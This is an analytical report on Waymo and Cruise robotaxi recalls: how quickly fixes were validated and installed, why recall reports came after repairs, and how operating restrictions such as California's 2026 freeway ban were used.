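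Installing the fix for the towed pickup problem took most of the time. Two collisions within minutes were hard to overlook, and the first cars received corrected software on day 9. Waymo then took 23 days to install it on 444 cars. Two years later it updated 3,067 cars in about half that time, so the size of the fleet does not explain the delay. Waymo gave no reason, but the period included Christmas and New Year, and the company may have seen little need to hurry because it considered such tow trucks exceptionally rare.

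The pole fix was the quickest of Waymo's three fixes. The company began changing the map on the day of the crash and had new software on the first cars eight days later. All cars were using the new map within two days of its June 4 release. A map edit is probably easier to check than new driving software, since it affects the car only where someone has drawn a line on the map.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA one day and updated all 300 cars the next. It kept investigating for four more days, partly to "evaluate the software updates", so some of the checking took place after the cars had the new software.

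### Speed against validation

Releasing a fix quickly reduces repeats of the old fault but leaves less time to find new ones. Waymo's recall reports outline how the company handles this. A Field Safety Committee reviews events from the road, oversees work on a correction, and can decide to release it ahead of the normal schedule. The correction must pass validation before any driverless car receives it. A separate Safety Board decides whether to file a recall. The reports do not describe the tests, the standard a release must meet, or who can stop one.

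After validation, Waymo stages the rollout by installing the software on part of the fleet at a time. A regression may then show while most cars still have the old version. This method is good at catching common faults but poor at catching rare ones, such as the school-bus fault. If an average of a tenth of the fleet had the faulty version during the roughly 26 days between its release in August 2025 and its broad installation in mid-September, those cars would have driven about 740,000 miles. At one citation per 1.2 million miles, there would be a 54 percent chance of no citation. Even one citation would have been hard to recognize as a sign of a new fault, because Waymo cars had passed school buses before.

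How long a company should spend validating a fix depends on how much harm each day of delay is likely to cause. The school-bus fault led to about 0.24 citations a day. The towed-vehicle fault occurred once in roughly 10 million miles, so if Waymo's fleet was driving 20,000 miles a day in December 2023, each day of delay meant an expected 0.002 further occurrences, about 120 times fewer. A collision is worse than a citation, but these collisions were minor, so a slow, careful rollout was easier to justify for the towed-pickup fault than for the school-bus fault.

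The risk of releasing a fix too early is harder to estimate. Suppose six days of validation lower the chance that a hotfix contains a serious new fault from 5 percent to 1 percent. In those six days, the old school-bus fault would lead to about 1.44 more citations. The wait is worthwhile only if the new fault would do at least as much harm as 36 citations (1.44 divided by the 0.04 reduction in risk). Another fault like the school-bus one, lasting 50 days, would do less harm than that, but a fault that made cars brake too late for pedestrians would do far more. Engineers changing how a car waits for a school bus have to consider such braking faults, because the same planner also controls when the car brakes for people.

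Installing an update in stages usually does less harm than delaying it for the whole fleet over the same period. If Waymo updated the cars at a steady pace over 12 days, the average car waited six days, which is equivalent to leaving the whole fleet on the old software for six days. That again comes to about 1.4 citations. Updating every car at once, as Cruise did, would have avoided those citations but exposed all 3,067 cars to any mistake in the hotfix on the first day.

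### Why the recall reports came after the repairs

In all four cases, every car had the fix before the company filed its report. An ordinary carmaker usually needs the recall to make the repair, because it has to tell owners to bring in their cars. Waymo and Cruise operated their own fleets and could install software without telling anyone outside the company. The law did not require an earlier report, because the deadline is counted from when the company decides that a safety defect exists.

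Both companies decided late in the process whether the problem was a safety defect. Cruise decided four days after updating its cars, when it had completed its investigation. In the school bus case, Waymo's committee began an analysis of "comparative safety risk" on the same day that it approved the hotfix, and the Safety Board considered the results on December 2. Waymo therefore treated whether to fix the problem and whether it was a safety defect as separate questions, and answered the second 33 days after the first. A company also benefits from this order, because a report causes less alarm when every car has already been repaired.

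NHTSA learned of each collision within four days. Cruise reported its crash the next day, and Waymo talked to NHTSA about the two contacts with the pickup four days after they happened. Two days after the pole crash, NHTSA was asking Waymo about it. The formal accounts of the defects came later, with the number of cars affected and the cause, as far as the company described one.

Unlike the other cases, the school-bus case involved no crash to report. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report. A week after Waymo had updated every car, the agency was still asking whether the company had an appropriate fix.

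The public learned later still. Waymo told Austin's school district on November 17, before the recall, that updates had resolved the issue, according to Community Impact, a local news outlet. But the first public account of the conflict between waiting for a bus and getting out of its way came in December. If bus drivers had known earlier that a waiting Waymo car might start moving again, they could have held children back until it was clear what the car would do. Earlier publication would have mattered less to the public in the case of the pickup, since other drivers could do little about it. Other robotaxi companies could have used the information to test their own software.

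Waymo had little reason to wait before reporting the school bus fault. An early report may give the wrong cause or include cars without the fault, and reporting every suspicion would make the serious cases harder to notice. But by October 30 Waymo had identified the behaviour, written a correction and judged the matter urgent enough for a hotfix. If the Safety Board had decided on a recall that day, the report would have been due by November 6, a month before NHTSA received it.

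Waymo also finished updating its cars before filing a recall on November 19, 2026, about intersections where police officers direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the update was finished on November 6. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that on May 8 a Waymo car stopped as an officer had directed, then moved off and collided with another vehicle after passing traffic blocked its view of the officer. It also reports that installation began in mid-September. If these dates are right, the first car received the fix about 130 days after the crash and the last after 182, far slower than in any of the four earlier recalls.

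### What a fast installation leaves open

A company can begin to find out whether new software works only once it is installed on every car. Even then, cars may still do the dangerous thing the update was meant to prevent.

Failures can recur after a fix because it addresses only the cause engineers have found. Waymo's hotfix changed how its cars behave when they are waiting for a school bus and seem to be blocking another vehicle. The cars passed more school buses afterwards, in at least one case for a different reason. A very fast fix is more likely to miss other causes because engineers have had less time to look for them.

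Rare faults also make it hard to tell whether a fix worked, because a quiet period afterward is weak evidence. To be 95 percent confident that a fault has become rarer than one event in 10 million miles, a company needs about 30 million miles without one. At 20,000 miles a day, Waymo would have needed about four years after the collisions with the pickup to drive that far. At its 2026 pace of 2.7 million miles a week, it needs 11 weeks, provided that the cars still encounter such tow trucks about as often. Waymo could declare its remedy installed on day 32, but it could not have known from road data by then that the remedy worked.

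Simulation can fill part of this gap by replaying the event with the new software. Cruise concluded within six days that the bus problem "would not recur", and it must have relied largely on such tests, because 300 cars could not have encountered enough articulated buses under the right conditions in that time. The conclusion may well have been correct for the scenario Cruise described, but it would not cover other ways a car could lose sight of part of a bus.

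### Restricting where and when the cars drive

A company that does not yet have a fix can keep its cars away from the hazard. This can take effect within hours, and engineers do not need to know the exact cause. It works best for hazards with a known place or time. Waymo could close freeways to its cars, but nobody could have predicted which streets a badly towed pickup would appear on.

School buses are a suitable case because a district knows when they run. Austin's request covered about eight hours of each school day, or about a quarter of the week. According to Community Impact, the district asked again on December 4, after a 20th citation, and Waymo refused.

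Waymo had some reason to refuse in November. The hotfix had just reached every car, and the suspension would have covered both rush hours, when many people want rides. If Waymo's cars injure pedestrians as rarely as the company claims, moving those rides to human drivers could also have led to more injuries. Waymo's case was weaker by December 4, because the most recent passing had happened two weeks after the last cars received the hotfix. Austin's cameras recorded six passings between then and mid-January, and a suspension during bus hours would probably have prevented nearly all of them. Waymo could also have agreed to a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with bus stops when buses were due.

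Several times in 2026, flooded roads and freeway construction zones led Waymo to restrict its fleet before it had new software. The order was the opposite in the four earlier cases.

### Flooded roads

The Waymo car that drove into floodwater on April 20, 2026, had detected the water and slowed down, but its software apparently did not treat the water as a reason to stop. That same day, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive. It decided on a recall on April 24 and filed its report with NHTSA on May 1. In the report, Waymo described the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes", so it was treating the rules on which roads its cars could use as part of the system's design.

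These limits were an interim remedy. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated May 11, records that the final remedy was still under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report. NHTSA had a report on this defect 11 days after the event and was making the information public by day 21. A company that has decided to file a report can evidently do so before a permanent fix exists.

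The restriction was quick but probably too narrow. Keeping cars off faster roads with a high risk of flooding requires predicting where floods will occur. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Those streets may have been slower roads outside the restriction, or faster roads that the forecasts missed. Pausing service in a whole area is much cruder but does not require predicting individual floods.

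### Freeway construction zones

The freeway recall took longer and involved more attempts. Waymo's Field Safety Committee first restricted freeway driving after six cars entered construction zones in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19. The committee began reviewing these events on April 20 and lifted the restriction once Waymo had made its first changes.

The seven cars that entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18 drove between cones, whereas the cars in Phoenix had missed signs on ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had identified and dealt with the root causes. Its Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8, so in this case Waymo reported the problem before fixing it. In its original filing, Waymo promised software improvements but gave no date for them.

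The new software began reaching cars on June 16, and all of them had it by June 29, 79 days after the first event. Waymo said the software would recognize construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote assistance agents better able to help a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25, before all the cars had been updated, presumably with cars that already had the new software.

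In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman grouped the freeway case with the floods and the school buses, arguing that in all three Waymo kept driving after a quick fix and had further problems. He also criticized Waymo's apparent inaction after the single event of April 11, and asked why it had not filed recalls when it first made the fixes. The freeway case supports his argument best, since seven cars entered closed lanes a month after the first fix. The floods fit less well, because Waymo decided on a recall within four days and its report mentions no earlier fix. But Waymo's response to that one flooded road supports his complaint about April 11, because it shows that the company can restrict its whole fleet on the day of a single event.

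Koopman concludes more broadly that operating restrictions are hard to make work because a company cannot track every hazard in real time. This is persuasive for restrictions that depend on knowing where the hazard is, such as avoiding floods or mapped construction, but it applies much less to a complete ban on freeway driving. No report describes a driverless Waymo car entering a freeway construction zone while such a ban was in force, and the seven cars in May did so after the company had replaced the first restriction with a narrower one.

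### California's freeway ban

Closed-lane incidents recurred later in the year despite the June remedy. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported from the recall documents that Waymo cars had eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None led to a collision or an injury. October 1 is 94 days after the last car received the June software. If there were no such incidents in between, then three months without one did not show that the problem was fixed. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo expanded its California service area in August, so the cars may also have been encountering more closures.

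Two of the incidents led California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars in the state, to act. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) dates them to November 5 and 6. In the first, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on U.S. 101 near Burlingame. In the second, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to Rivers.

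Waymo's June software fix did not fully cover the second incident. It improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but police can slow traffic anywhere on a freeway.

On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. CBS News reported that the DMV also said the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections after May. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its corrections work, with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

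Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety. It still offered rides on city streets. The DMV could impose a suspension in a day, while Austin's school district had twice asked for one without success. The DMV also left the burden of proof with Waymo, which had itself decided when to return to the freeways in spring and again in June.

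Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, on November 19. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, compared with 3,871 in June. It is unclear whether the autumn incidents had the same software cause as the spring ones. On November 30, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy and that the only one in place was keeping the cars off freeways.
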